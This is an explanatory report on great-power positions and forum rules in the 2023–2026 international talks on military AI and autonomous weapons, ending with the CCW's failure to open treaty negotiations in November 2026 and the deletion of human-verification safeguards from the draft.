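# Great-power rivalry and the international talks on military AI since the mid-2020s

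## Where do governments discuss military AI, and how does each forum decide?

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is any use of AI by armed forces, from suggesting targets and planning operations to moving supplies and steering drones. Since 2023 governments have discussed it in three main forums. The oldest is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members meet in Geneva. The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023. The United Nations General Assembly in New York has passed resolutions on the subject every year since 2023.

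The United States, China and Russia all belong to the CCW and the Assembly, while REAIM has no members. Because the rules differ, one government's objection can end a proposal at the CCW in Geneva but have little effect at the Assembly in New York.

### Autonomous weapons and military AI at large

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. UN documents use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. An example would be a drone that flies to an area, recognises a vehicle as a target and strikes it without anyone approving the strike. Armed forces already deploy such weapons in Ukraine, according to *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a brief from Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign for a treaty on them.

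Most military AI systems are not autonomous weapons. Targeting-support software, for example, sifts intelligence and suggests whom or what to attack, and a person then decides. The best-known case is Israel's operations in Gaza. At a CCW meeting in November 2024, the Palestinian delegation attributed the high number of civilian deaths there to AI systems such as Lavender, which reportedly marks people as suspected militants. Israel answered that it uses no AI system that chooses targets autonomously and that people handle the identification of targets, as Varella reported in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (2024). On Israel's account, Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, regardless of any harm its use has caused.

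Governments discuss autonomous weapons separately from other military uses of AI, partly because of the CCW's scope. Its members may add rules on further categories of conventional weapons, but a program that plans fuel deliveries is not a weapon. The talks also began at different times. The political scientist Elvira Rosert notes in *Majorities, Not Consensus* (2021) that the CCW's expert talks on autonomous weapons go back to 2014. The first REAIM summit took up the wider field nine years later. The likely remedies differ too. States can ban or restrict a class of weapon, as they did with blinding lasers, but hardly anyone proposes a ban on military software as such. The General Assembly deals with both subjects, but in separate resolutions.

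### The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

The CCW is a framework treaty. Its main text covers how states join, meet and add rules, and separate agreements called protocols contain the actual bans and restrictions. *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a page from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, lists five protocols, covering fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and unexploded munitions left after wars. States adopted the most recent one in 2003.

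A CCW protocol legally binds only the states that accept it. Under the treaty text in the ICRC's *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (2005), a state must accept at least two protocols when it joins and can choose whether to accept the others. A new protocol takes effect six months after twenty states have consented to it. The United States joined the CCW in 1995 but accepted the protocol on incendiary weapons only in 2009. UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* lists 111 parties that had accepted the ban on blinding lasers by March 2025 and 99 that had accepted the protocol on unexploded munitions.

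So a government that dislikes a draft protocol could let it pass and decline to join it. But governments have not always done this. Rosert recounts that opponents of bans on anti-personnel mines and, later, cluster munitions kept both bans out of the CCW, so supporters had to negotiate them elsewhere.

The treaty has 128 parties, including India, Israel and the three great powers, but not Iran or North Korea. Other states, UN bodies and the International Committee of the Red Cross may attend as observers. Non-governmental organisations can sit in on public meetings and submit papers. Under the United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006), they may speak only if the presiding officer invites them and the meeting approves.

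#### Expert group, mandate and Review Conference

A Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in 2017, does the drafting on autonomous weapons. Despite the name, most participants are diplomats and officials who speak for their governments. Any party may send a delegation.

A mandate sets such a group's topic, deadline and intended kind of result. The United Nations' *Final report* (2025) reproduces the expert group's mandate for 2024 to 2026, which was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An "instrument" can be a binding treaty or a political declaration, so states that wanted a treaty and states that did not could draft the same text without first settling which it would be. The group met for ten days a year and adopted its final report on 4 September 2026.

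The expert group could not open treaty negotiations without a new mandate from the parties, who meet every year and hold a larger Review Conference about every five years. The group had to report to the seventh Review Conference, scheduled for November 2026.

#### The consensus rule

All these CCW bodies decide by consensus. In *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (2026), two UN disarmament officials, Ebo and Prizeman, define consensus as the absence of a formal objection, and a request for a vote counts as an objection. Consensus is weaker than unanimity, because a state can dislike half a text, let it through, and put its reservations on record afterwards. But any single state, whatever its size, can stop a decision by objecting.

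Deciding by consensus also makes it harder to work out who is responsible for a deadlock. Ebo and Prizeman observe that in the Conference on Disarmament, another consensus body in Geneva, governments can stay silent and "hide behind" the one delegation that objects. A record of objections therefore lists only the governments that spoke up, and the real opposition may be larger.

The consensus rule comes from a precedent set in 1980. The word "consensus" does not appear in Article 8 of the treaty, which covers amendments and new protocols, as the arms-control blog Disarmament Insight (2011) pointed out. Under Article 8, states adopt a new protocol "in the same manner as this Convention". Rosert explains that they adopted the convention itself without a vote because the delegates could not agree on how to vote. In 1995 the UN's legal office advised that this precedent had created no rule for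 the future and that the parties were free to choose another procedure.

Rosert concludes that a majority of the parties could switch to two-thirds voting. The legal argument looks reasonable, but it has made no political progress, and habit is only part of the reason. Ebo and Prizeman credit consensus with bringing militarily significant states into the CCW, even though it has slowed the work. Those states might leave if others could outvote them. The expert group's mandate also explicitly required the group to decide by consensus.

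The convention explicitly lets a majority of its parties start a negotiation. Any party may propose a new protocol to the UN Secretary-General, who then asks all the others for their views. If more than half agree (65 of 128), the Secretary-General must convene a conference open to every state. Stop Killer Robots urged governments to use this route if the Review Conference failed. But the conference would still have to adopt its protocol "in the same manner" as the convention, so states would face the argument about 1980 again.

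States also need consensus on small procedural matters. In November 2024 Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure for the CCW's annual meeting unless the others limited non-governmental organisations to one informal statement each, after states had finished their own discussions. Several delegations, including the United States, rejected the condition. By Varella's account, the dispute took up almost all of the first of the meeting's three days, and the debate then went ahead informally. A year later the regional groups struggled to find anyone to chair the meeting. Uganda's ambassador agreed to do so on the understanding that it would be held on a single day with no general debate. The meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks.

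### The REAIM summits

REAIM summits are not based on a treaty. A host government invites other states, and companies, researchers and campaigners also attend. The summits in The Hague (2023), Seoul (2024) and A Coruña, Spain (2026) each produced a short document of principles: a "Call to Action", a "Blueprint for Action" and "Pathways to Action". The 2026 text covers human responsibility for a system from design to use and the application of international law to military AI, among other topics.

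Each government decides for itself whether to endorse the document. There is no vote or consensus requirement, so a state that dislikes the text can decline to endorse it, but no state, however powerful, can block it. A large power can still influence the wording beforehand, since the hosts would like its endorsement.

Endorsement creates no legal duty. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singapore research school RSIS, nevertheless uses the number of endorsements as a measure of support for limits on military AI, and describes it as worrying that only 40 of the 85 states at A Coruña had signed up. The measure is rough, because a government can endorse with little commitment and may hold back for reasons unrelated to the text.

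### The General Assembly

All 193 UN members have one vote each in the General Assembly. Proposals on arms go first to its First Committee, which covers disarmament and international security and also includes every member, and then to the full Assembly for adoption. Most questions need a simple majority. Important ones, such as those on peace and security, need two-thirds, as the United Nations' *About the General Assembly* explains. Only votes for and against count towards either threshold, so an abstention does not block a proposal.

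The First Committee routinely votes on disarmament proposals. At the session that began in September 2025, it adopted 63 proposals, 49 of them by vote, and held another 160 votes on individual paragraphs, according to Ebo and Prizeman's count.

The UN General Assembly's resolutions on military AI are not binding. Under Article 10 of the UN Charter, the Assembly may discuss and recommend, but it has no general power to make law for its members. Resolution 80/57, on autonomous weapons, therefore "calls upon" the CCW's parties to work towards completing the expert group's text "with a view to future negotiations". According to Ebo and Prizeman, a contested vote has a further drawback, because diplomats like to reuse language that everyone has already accepted and are less ready to treat wording as settled when it passed over objections.

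The Assembly can also convene meetings open to a much wider range of participants than the CCW's. Under resolution 80/58, which covers military AI in general, it called a three-day meeting for "informal exchanges" in Geneva in June 2026. Scientists, companies and campaigners could participate fully alongside governments, according to UNODA's meeting page. The only planned outcome was a factual summary for the First Committee.

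### One proposal, three outcomes

Suppose that 120 states back a rule under which a person must approve every attack on human beings, and that two states oppose it.

If the two states object to a proposal in the CCW, the chair finds no consensus and the proposal fails. Perhaps more often, the two would agree not to object if the wording were weakened, and the 120 states would have to decide whether the weaker text was worth adopting. The 120 could also convene a conference by majority, but the two could object again there.

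If 120 states at a REAIM summit endorsed a document and two did not, the document would record what those 120 governments think is right, but it would not legally bind any of them.

In the UN General Assembly, a proposal with 120 votes for and two against passes, even if every other member abstains. It then becomes a recommendation to all 193 members, including the two that opposed it. The Assembly can also adopt the text of a treaty, as it did with the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons. Negotiators had worked on that treaty under a consensus rule until March 2013, when Iran, North Korea and Syria objected. Some delegations argued that overwhelming support amounted to consensus, but the president of the conference ruled that it did not. Supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it in April by 154 votes to three, with 23 abstentions.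 Such a treaty binds only the states that join it, so the objectors can stay outside.

None of the three forums can impose a rule on the two opponents, but the forums differ in whether those two can stop the other 120 governments from adopting one.

| Forum | Who takes part | How it decides | Legal force | 120 for, 2 against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCW | 128 parties; others observe | Consensus | A protocol binds states that accept it; expert group reports bind nobody | Blocked |
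| REAIM | States the host invites, with companies, researchers and campaigners | Each state endorses or declines | None | 120 endorse |
| General Assembly | 193 UN members | Majority vote | Resolutions recommend; a treaty binds states that join it | Adopted |

### Main meetings, 2023–2026

- February 2023: first REAIM summit, The Hague
- 15–17 November 2023: CCW annual meeting, Geneva; new mandate for the expert group
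- December 2023: first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons
- March and August 2024: expert group sessions, Geneva
- September 2024: second REAIM summit, Seoul
- 13–15 November 2024: CCW annual meeting, Geneva
- December 2024: first General Assembly resolution on military AI at large (79/239)
- March and September 2025: expert group sessions, Geneva
- May 2025: General Assembly consultations on autonomous weapons, New York
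- 12 November 2025: CCW annual meeting, Geneva
- 1 December 2025: General Assembly resolutions 80/57 (autonomous weapons) and 80/58 (military AI)
- 4–5 February 2026: third REAIM summit, A Coruña
- 2–6 March 2026: expert group session, Geneva
- 15–17 June 2026: informal exchanges on military AI, Geneva
- 31 August–4 September 2026: last expert group session under the 2023 mandate, Geneva
- 7–9 September 2026: preparatory committee for the Review Conference, Geneva
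- October–November 2026: First Committee session, New York
- 16–20 November 2026 (scheduled dates): Seventh Review Conference of the CCW, Geneva

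## What do the United States, China and Russia each want from these talks?

The United States and Russia oppose a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. China says it would accept one, but defines the weapons to be banned so narrowly that the ban probably wouldn't cover any that an army would want. All three governments agree that people must remain responsible for the use of force. They also prefer the CCW, where each of them can block a decision alone, to other forums.

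Diplomats in Geneva argue in legal and humanitarian terms and seldom mention what their own armed forces are building, so observers must partly infer the military interests behind their positions.

### The United States

American diplomats argue that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. International humanitarian law requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, to call off attacks whose harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain, and to take precautions before attacking. These duties fall on states and people, not machines. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon is responsible for the result, just as with an artillery barrage. They say a new treaty would add nothing if governments also check each new weapon against the law before fielding it. The researcher Gerald Mako groups the United States and Russia among the "traditionalists"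 who reason this way in *No New Rules Needed* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US military academy.

Most governments at the CCW's Review Conference in November 2026 disagreed, holding that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions, according to the legal news service Jurist. Suppose a commander sends a drone over a town to hunt armoured vehicles, and its software mistakes an ambulance for one. The law plainly forbids attacking ambulances, but it is much less clear how reliable the software had to be before the commander could lawfully use it there. A treaty could set a minimum level of reliability for all countries, whereas the United States would let each government set its own.

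The United States has preferred voluntary guidelines to a treaty under both Biden and Trump. In February 2023 the Biden administration launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which other governments could join without taking on any legal duty. Jurist reported that the Trump administration also favoured non-binding norms at the 2026 conference.

The bigger change is that Washington now accepts less non-binding language. Under Biden, the United States voted for the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons, but in 2025 it voted against one. Trump's national security memorandum of June 2026 also rescinded Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*.

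#### The Pentagon's directive

The US armed forces have their own rules on autonomous weapons, set out in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), usually known as Directive 3000.09. The Biden administration updated the directive in January 2023 but left its core unchanged, according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023).

The directive's central rule is that designers must build weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not define "appropriate", so the level can vary with the weapon and the situation. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each strike. Developers must test the weapons under realistic conditions. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before troops receive them.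 Some types are exempt from this review, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming missiles.

On 5 June 2026 Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* gave the Secretary of War, as the administration calls the defence secretary, until 3 September to update the directive and required him to review it every year after that. In late September the government had still not published a new version, Tan (2026) reported in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, citing the Washington Post.

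The memorandum gives only general aims for the update, such as keeping pace with AI and respecting the chain of command. Critics fear that the Pentagon will loosen the rules. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a rapid rewrite. He asked how the Pentagon would protect its own troops and allies if a new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or left commanders less room for judgment (Gallego, 2026). His letter is evidence of concern in Congress, but it does not show what the Pentagon has drafted.

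Some senators want to make part of the directive harder to change. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would write some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The bill would also forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it does not define those levels either.

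Even the directive's definitions are disputed. The Just Security article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* traces their influence on wider debates, including a February 2026 disagreement between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over using its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons.

#### The military interest

The Pentagon is adopting AI quickly and wants few outside limits on how it does so. US forces used an Anthropic chatbot to identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, according to a Washington Post report that the Ukrainian outlet NV summarised in *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026). At the end of September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer.

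The June memorandum applies the same thinking to suppliers. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), no company or other body may, without prior approval, disable or modify an AI system that US troops depend on. Like a treaty, a supplier's terms of use could let someone outside the US government restrict what its forces do with AI.

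This interest was clearest at the September 2026 drafting session in Geneva. NV, citing the Post, reports that American and Russian diplomats had several safeguards removed from the expert group's text, including a requirement that people verify targets identified by AI before a strike. That requirement would have covered the kind of targeting the United States had just used in Iran.

Yet the Pentagon's own directive, as Tan notes, contains provisions similar to some of the deleted ones that the United States resisted at the UN. One likely reason is that the Pentagon can rewrite its directive at any time, and in September it was under orders to do so. Language in an international text is harder to take back, and other governments could later turn it into law. The State Department did not answer the Post's questions, so this explanation is an inference.

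### Russia

Russia also argues that existing humanitarian law is enough, and its delegates are less open to further standards of any kind. They accept that a person must be responsible for lethal force, and say this is the official who assigns a mission and orders its execution. But Russia holds that each state should decide the "forms and methods" of human control for itself, according to the Lieber Institute analysis, and it rejects any common international standard such as "meaningful human control", the phrase many treaty supporters use.

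Russia lists several ways for a state to keep control:

- building in reliability and fail-safes
- limiting the types of target, the area or the duration of an attack
- testing the weapon and training its operators
- keeping the ability to intervene or switch the weapon off

Most supporters of a treaty would want the same measures. The dispute is about who decides whether a state has done enough. If each government chooses its own form of control, no other government can show that it has done too little.

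Russian diplomats add that autonomous weapons could protect civilians, because machines do not get tired or panic and can combine data from many sensors. If this proves true of some weapons, it is a reason to allow them, but states could still need a common test for telling them apart from worse ones.

#### The CCW and the "balance"

Russia wants the CCW to be the only forum for talks on autonomous weapons. It told the UN in 2024 that moving the subject to any other forum, including the UN itself, "seems counterproductive".

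Russia's main statement of policy is a working paper that it gave the expert group in March 2024. It argued in the paper that the group must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests and decide by consensus. Jurist reported that the Russian delegation cited the paper again at the Review Conference in November 2026.

Russia (2018) praised the CCW for its "reasonable balance between humanitarian concerns and legitimate defense interests". Russia (2024) repeated the point in a paper for that November's CCW meeting and added that the balance comes about "through consensus decisions". Under a consensus rule, each state judges for itself whether the balance is right, and Russia can object until the text suits it. Russia has no veto in the General Assembly, where it voted in 2024 against the resolution on autonomous weapons as a whole and against ten of its paragraphs separately.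 The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) called the resolution's goal "unacceptable".

Russia also wants the CCW talks to remain a matter for governments. On 31 August 2026 its delegate agreed to confirm the expert group's rules of procedure on the understanding that campaigners would not "politicise" the work. He warned that the agreement would lapse if campaigners accused any state, according to the machine transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

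In 2018 Russia called the talks speculative, partly because nobody was operating autonomous weapons. That argument is now out of date. In July 2026 Ukraine reported an AI-guided Russian drone for the first time, which hit a propane tank at a fuel station in Zaporizhzhia, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of Guardian coverage. Russia still opposes new law, so its opposition probably never depended on the absence of such weapons.

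#### The military interest

Russia is fighting a large drone war in which both sides jam radio links. Jamming can cut a drone off from its pilot and make it useless, so Russia controls some drones through fibre-optic cables and has been adding machine vision so that drones can find targets by themselves. A rule requiring a live human decision for every strike would be hardest to follow with drones designed to work without contact with a pilot.

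In the Lieber Institute article, Mako uses this war to test Russia's claim that such technology protects civilians. Short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, 120 per cent more casualties than in 2024. He concludes that Russia's use of AI-assisted drones has worsened compliance with the law.

The figures are damning evidence about Russian conduct but weaker evidence about autonomous weapons. Many of these drones have a human pilot, and Mako himself describes operators who deliberately hunted civilians through a live video link. A rule on autonomous weapons would not have covered those attacks, which were already illegal. But the attacks undercut Russia's assurance that a responsible human commander and existing law are enough protection.

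Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, has defended the changes that Russia and the United States made to the Geneva text. In Lenta.ru's *Переговоры по урегулированию ИИ в военной сфере* (2026), he argued that the two delegations were removing value judgments and bringing the draft into line with existing law. He said that everyone values human dignity, but asked how it could be turned into specific treaty provisions. That is a fair question about "ethical considerations", but it does not explain the removal of a clause that was already a specific instruction to check targets before a strike.

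### China

China's position is harder to determine because it supports a treaty in principle, and the dispute is about what that treaty would ban. China also wants the talks to stay in the CCW, which it called "the most appropriate forum" in its *Working paper* (2025).

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones. It gives five characteristics of the unacceptable kind:

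1. **Lethality:** the weapon carries enough explosive or other means to kill.
2. **Autonomy:** no human intervenes or has control at any point in the task.
3. **Impossibility of termination:** nobody can stop the weapon once it has started.
4. **Indiscriminate killing:** it kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
5. **Evolution:** it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

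China proposed a legal ban on systems with *all* five, modeled on the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers. It would accept highly autonomous weapons as long as they remain under human control, people can suspend them at any time, and their use complies with humanitarian law. It said governments should regulate these weapons, with each choosing its own measures.

In 2018 China offered the five features as a definition of lethal autonomous weapons in general, according to *China's position on autonomous weapons*, an online essay. By 2022 it used them to describe only the worst class, and had added a second class for states to regulate. This moved China somewhat closer to the many governments that want to ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest, but the set of weapons it would ban stayed the same.

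#### Why critics say the ban would cover almost nothing

The ban covers only weapons that meet every condition, so a designer can avoid it by making a weapon that fails one. A hypothetical drone flies into an area, looks for tanks and destroys any it finds. It has no radio link, so nobody can call it back.

| China's criterion | Does the tank-hunting drone meet it? |
|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes |
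| Autonomy | Yes, no person is involved after launch |
| Impossibility of termination | Yes, nobody can recall it |
| Indiscriminate killing | No, its software looks only for tanks |
| Evolution | No, its software does not change after launch |

Most people would call this drone an autonomous weapon, and it fits the expert group's description of one. China's ban would not apply to it, but the drone would not count as "acceptable" either, because nobody can suspend it. The Chinese paper does not explain what should happen to weapons that fit neither class.

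The fourth criterion weakens the ban most. Humanitarian law already forbids weapons that by their nature cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, so a treaty limited to such weapons would mostly repeat existing law. The third and fifth criteria describe a weapon that its owner can neither stop nor predict, which no sensible military would want. In the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), Mako calls the threshold "remarkably narrow" and notes that it excludes many systems China itself is developing. Some of these might still fail to tell civilians from combatants in a crowded setting.

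China comes closest to a reply in the 2022 paper itself, which argues that much of the technology also has civilian uses and that widening the discussion will make agreement harder. Autonomy in a reconnaissance drone, for example, raises no humanitarian concern. General bans could weaken legitimate defence. China also presents its list as open to discussion. It says the characteristics "include but [are] not limited to" the five, and it invites more specific tests for autonomy and evolution.

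The first point has some merit, since a narrow ban is easier to agree on than a broad one. Being able to add features to the list helps less than it seems to. A weapon must have every listed feature to be banned, so adding a sixth would narrow the ban further. To meet the criticism, China would have to make some features enough for a ban on their own, or at least in smaller combinations.

#### Has China's openness to a treaty cost it anything?

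China has so far given up no weapons and accepted no limits on them. In 2024 it backed a binding instrument, but only "when conditions are ripe", and it told the General Assembly's First Committee much the same in October 2025. According to the Lieber Institute, this condition means that states must first agree on definitions and scope. In the CCW, that agreement needs the consent of Russia and the United States.

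China held back even when support would have committed it to little. In November 2025 it abstained in the First Committee on what became resolution 80/57, the non-binding call to finish the expert group's draft. It also left a binding instrument out of the working paper it submitted to the CCW that month, and welcomed the expert group's "continuing its discussions".

At the Review Conference a year later, China again expressed support for a new protocol, or openness to one, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), another summary of the Guardian's reporting. But no treaty negotiation began, because Russia and the United States were opposed. China could appear more cooperative than its rivals without having to discuss which of its own weapons a protocol should cover.

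China donates annually to the CCW's support unit and helped pay for delegates from other countries to attend the expert group in August 2026. These payments earn it goodwill without restricting the People's Liberation Army.

China's five-part ban would hardly restrain either China or the United States, so China would need a broader definition to slow American weapons programmes by treaty. It might still sincerely want a treaty that holds both countries back, if it fears falling behind. In 2021 its arms-control envoy, Li Song, told the previous Review Conference that his government opposed using AI "to seek absolute military superiority", as SCMP's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare* reported.

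China more likely wants flexibility. Its paper allows highly autonomous weapons that a person supervises and can stop, without having to approve each target. The paper also leaves the detailed rules to national governments, so in practice China's position is closer to Russia's than its talk of a treaty suggests. This doesn't prove that China would refuse a serious protocol, since it has not yet been the only country standing in the way of one.

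### India, Israel, Britain, France and Germany

**India** has stayed close to the traditionalists on procedure and has spoken up for developing countries. In June 2026 its ambassador, Charanjeet Singh, told the UN's informal exchanges in Geneva that responsibility for force "cannot be transferred to machines". He also wanted talks on autonomous weapons to reflect "operational realities" and respect national jurisdictions, NDTV reported. India worries that rules could stigmatise the technology or keep poorer states from getting it. Singh warned that too many parallel forums could produce competing sets of rules.

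**Israel** opposes a binding instrument, according to campaigners and press reports. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026), published in Newsweek, reports that Nicole van Rooijen, the head of Stop Killer Robots, named Israel, the United States and Russia among about a dozen opponents. Israel's use of AI in Gaza gives it an interest in avoiding new limits.

Accounts of what Britain, France and Germany want conflict. Bot Mutiny, summarising the Guardian, listed all three among the states that resisted a binding law in November 2026 and preferred a non-binding agreement, but the same summary also described European and NATO states as supporting a new protocol or willing to accept one. In the governments' own statements, Britain's position differs from that of France and Germany.

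**Britain** has backed the talks but not a treaty. In *Autonomous Weapons*, a written answer to Parliament in November 2025, the foreign office minister Doughty (2025) called the CCW the appropriate forum because it is inclusive, expert and based on consensus. He supported the expert group's existing mandate, which left open whether the result should be binding. Britain did not join the 50 states that called in October 2026 for a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument, and it has argued in the past that existing humanitarian law is sufficient to regulate these weapons.

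**France and Germany** did join that call. A year earlier, they and 40 other states had declared the draft rules ready for negotiation, according to *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, by the British campaign group Article 36. Both also joined Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland in sponsoring a *Working paper* (2025) for that November's CCW meeting. France said the expert group's September 2026 report was a good enough basis for a mandate to ban "completely autonomous weapons systems" and regulate those with autonomous functions, according to Bot Mutiny.

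This record makes it unlikely that France and Germany opposed treaty negotiations as such. They may have accepted weaker wording late in the conference to get a decision, which a reporter there could have mistaken for resistance. France's formula also leaves some flexibility because, like China's list, it depends on how much autonomy a weapon needs before the ban applies, and few weapons might count as "completely" autonomous.

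## Why did the CCW fail to open treaty negotiations in November 2026?

The Review Conference could open treaty negotiations only if no party objected, and Russia objected. Its delegates rejected the word "negotiate" even after the treaty's supporters had stopped insisting on a binding result. The United States also opposed a binding treaty, so the plan might have failed even without Russia's objection. In the early hours of 21 November 2026, the parties settled for a weaker mandate. The expert group is to write an "instrument" by 2028, and governments will decide later whether it should be binding.

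The treaty's supporters had already suffered a setback in September, when the expert group dropped several safeguards from the draft they hoped to build on.

### From the first talks to a draft, 2013–2025

The CCW's parties took up autonomous weapons in 2013, when they asked their chair to convene informal meetings of experts. The meetings took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The Fifth Review Conference then created the formal expert group in 2016.

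In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles from the group, affirming that international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, that people remain responsible for decisions to use them, and that states should check whether new weapons are lawful. The principles are not binding and prohibit nothing. The United States, China and Russia could all accept them because the principles mostly restated existing duties.

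Many countries wanted the Sixth Review Conference, in December 2021, to open treaty negotiations. The United States, Russia, Britain, India and Israel were among the opponents, according to *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots* (Kahn, 2021). The conference instead told the expert group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (quoted in United Nations, 2022) and gave it ten days of meetings in 2022. Stop Killer Robots called this mandate ambiguous. The 2026 conference was the second review conference in a row at which supporters of a treaty asked for negotiations and did not get them.

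The three-year mandate of 2023 gave the group a more definite task, which was to produce a set of "elements" for an instrument. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked from a "rolling text", a single draft that he revised during the talks. The version of 18 December 2025 opened with a warning that nothing had reached consensus "until everything has reached consensus" (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025), so a government could accept a paragraph provisionally and reopen it in the final week.

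Support for negotiations nevertheless grew. In 2025, 42 states declared the draft ready for negotiation. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 such states by August 2026, including 66 CCW parties.

### The September 2026 session

The expert group met for the last time under that mandate from 31 August to 4 September. In den Bosch told delegates at the start that they had to finish the set of elements, "Nothing less, but also nothing more", according to the machine transcript from the United Nations (2026). If they failed, the Review Conference would have no agreed text to work from.

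#### The definition

One of the last disputes was over paragraph 25, which describes the weapons that the report covers. The wording of its central test barely changed between drafts. The December 2025 text described a combination of weapons and other technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention, and the September text used "is capable of" instead of "can".

Some delegations had wanted to define the weapons by their purpose or main function instead. According to the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch explained on the last day that the group had considered this and rejected it. The choice affects which weapons the report covers. A manufacturer might design a drone for use under close human supervision but also give it a mode in which it attacks alone. The drone's owner could argue that it was not an autonomous weapon under a test of purpose, but it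 is one under a test of capability.

The paragraph makes an exception for attacks in which the people in charge choose the time and the specific target or specific group of targets. In den Bosch said that a "specific group" meant something like a particular formation that those people had themselves identified. On his reading, the exception would cover a weapon sent to destroy four tanks at a named crossroads at a set time, but not one sent to destroy any tank it found in a valley, because the machine would then pick the individual targets.

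No delegation disputed this reading in the open meeting. But he gave it in a spoken statement, and a government that wants a wider exception could still argue that the paragraph's wording allows one.

#### Turkey's conditions

Turkey then said it was ready to accept the report, on conditions. It would read "must" as referring only to duties each state already had. In its view, the references to control and human judgment created no new standard and did not require constant human control of a weapon. It added that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty.

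Turkey, which has a substantial drone industry, also put its opposition on record in a statement, though press coverage of the talks focuses on the United States and Russia and rarely mentions it. Even if both countries had given way in November, the chair might still have had to find wording that Turkey could accept.

After the statement, In den Bosch suspended the session and proposed to "stop the clock", which formally keeps a meeting on its last day while the talks continue. Delegates were to reconvene in another room at half past seven that evening.

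#### What went, and who removed it

The Washington Post published the main account of the deletions, based on three unnamed people familiar with the talks and on documents it had seen. NV's summary of that report says the work on the text took about 15 hours, with the cameras off. The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice the size of other delegations, and made changes faster than the smaller delegations could follow.

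The Post reported that three provisions disappeared. The table compares them with the closest passages in the finished report, as described in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a detailed Japanese news account of the UN documents.

| Provision reported as deleted | What it would have added | Closest passage in the final report |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons must work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way | A standard for the machine's own behaviour | Limits on target types, duration, area and scale of operations; a way to stop the weapon where feasible |
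| Users must take ethical considerations into account | A duty beyond obeying the law | Responsibility "cannot be transferred" to machines |
| People must verify targets that AI has identified before a strike | A human check on the target itself | Use under a responsible human chain of command |

The loss of the third provision probably matters most. A commander can be responsible for a weapon, limit where it operates and keep the means to switch it off without seeing what it is about to hit. Under the report, states should still guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's judgment too readily. That is useful where someone reviews the machine's choices, but the report no longer requires that review.

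The evidence for the first deletion is more complicated. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that some participants in an online consultation for observers, held by in den Bosch in January 2026, already complained that predictability, reliability and traceability were missing from the draft. Either later drafts restored some of these words and they were deleted again at the September session, or the Post's sources described a much longer dispute as if it had happened in one week. Either way, a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons did not reach the final text despite wide support, as the Red Cross noted afterwards.

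The Post attributed the deletion of the provisions to the American and Russian delegations together, and neither government answered its questions. The session was closed, so outsiders cannot tell which government asked for each deletion.

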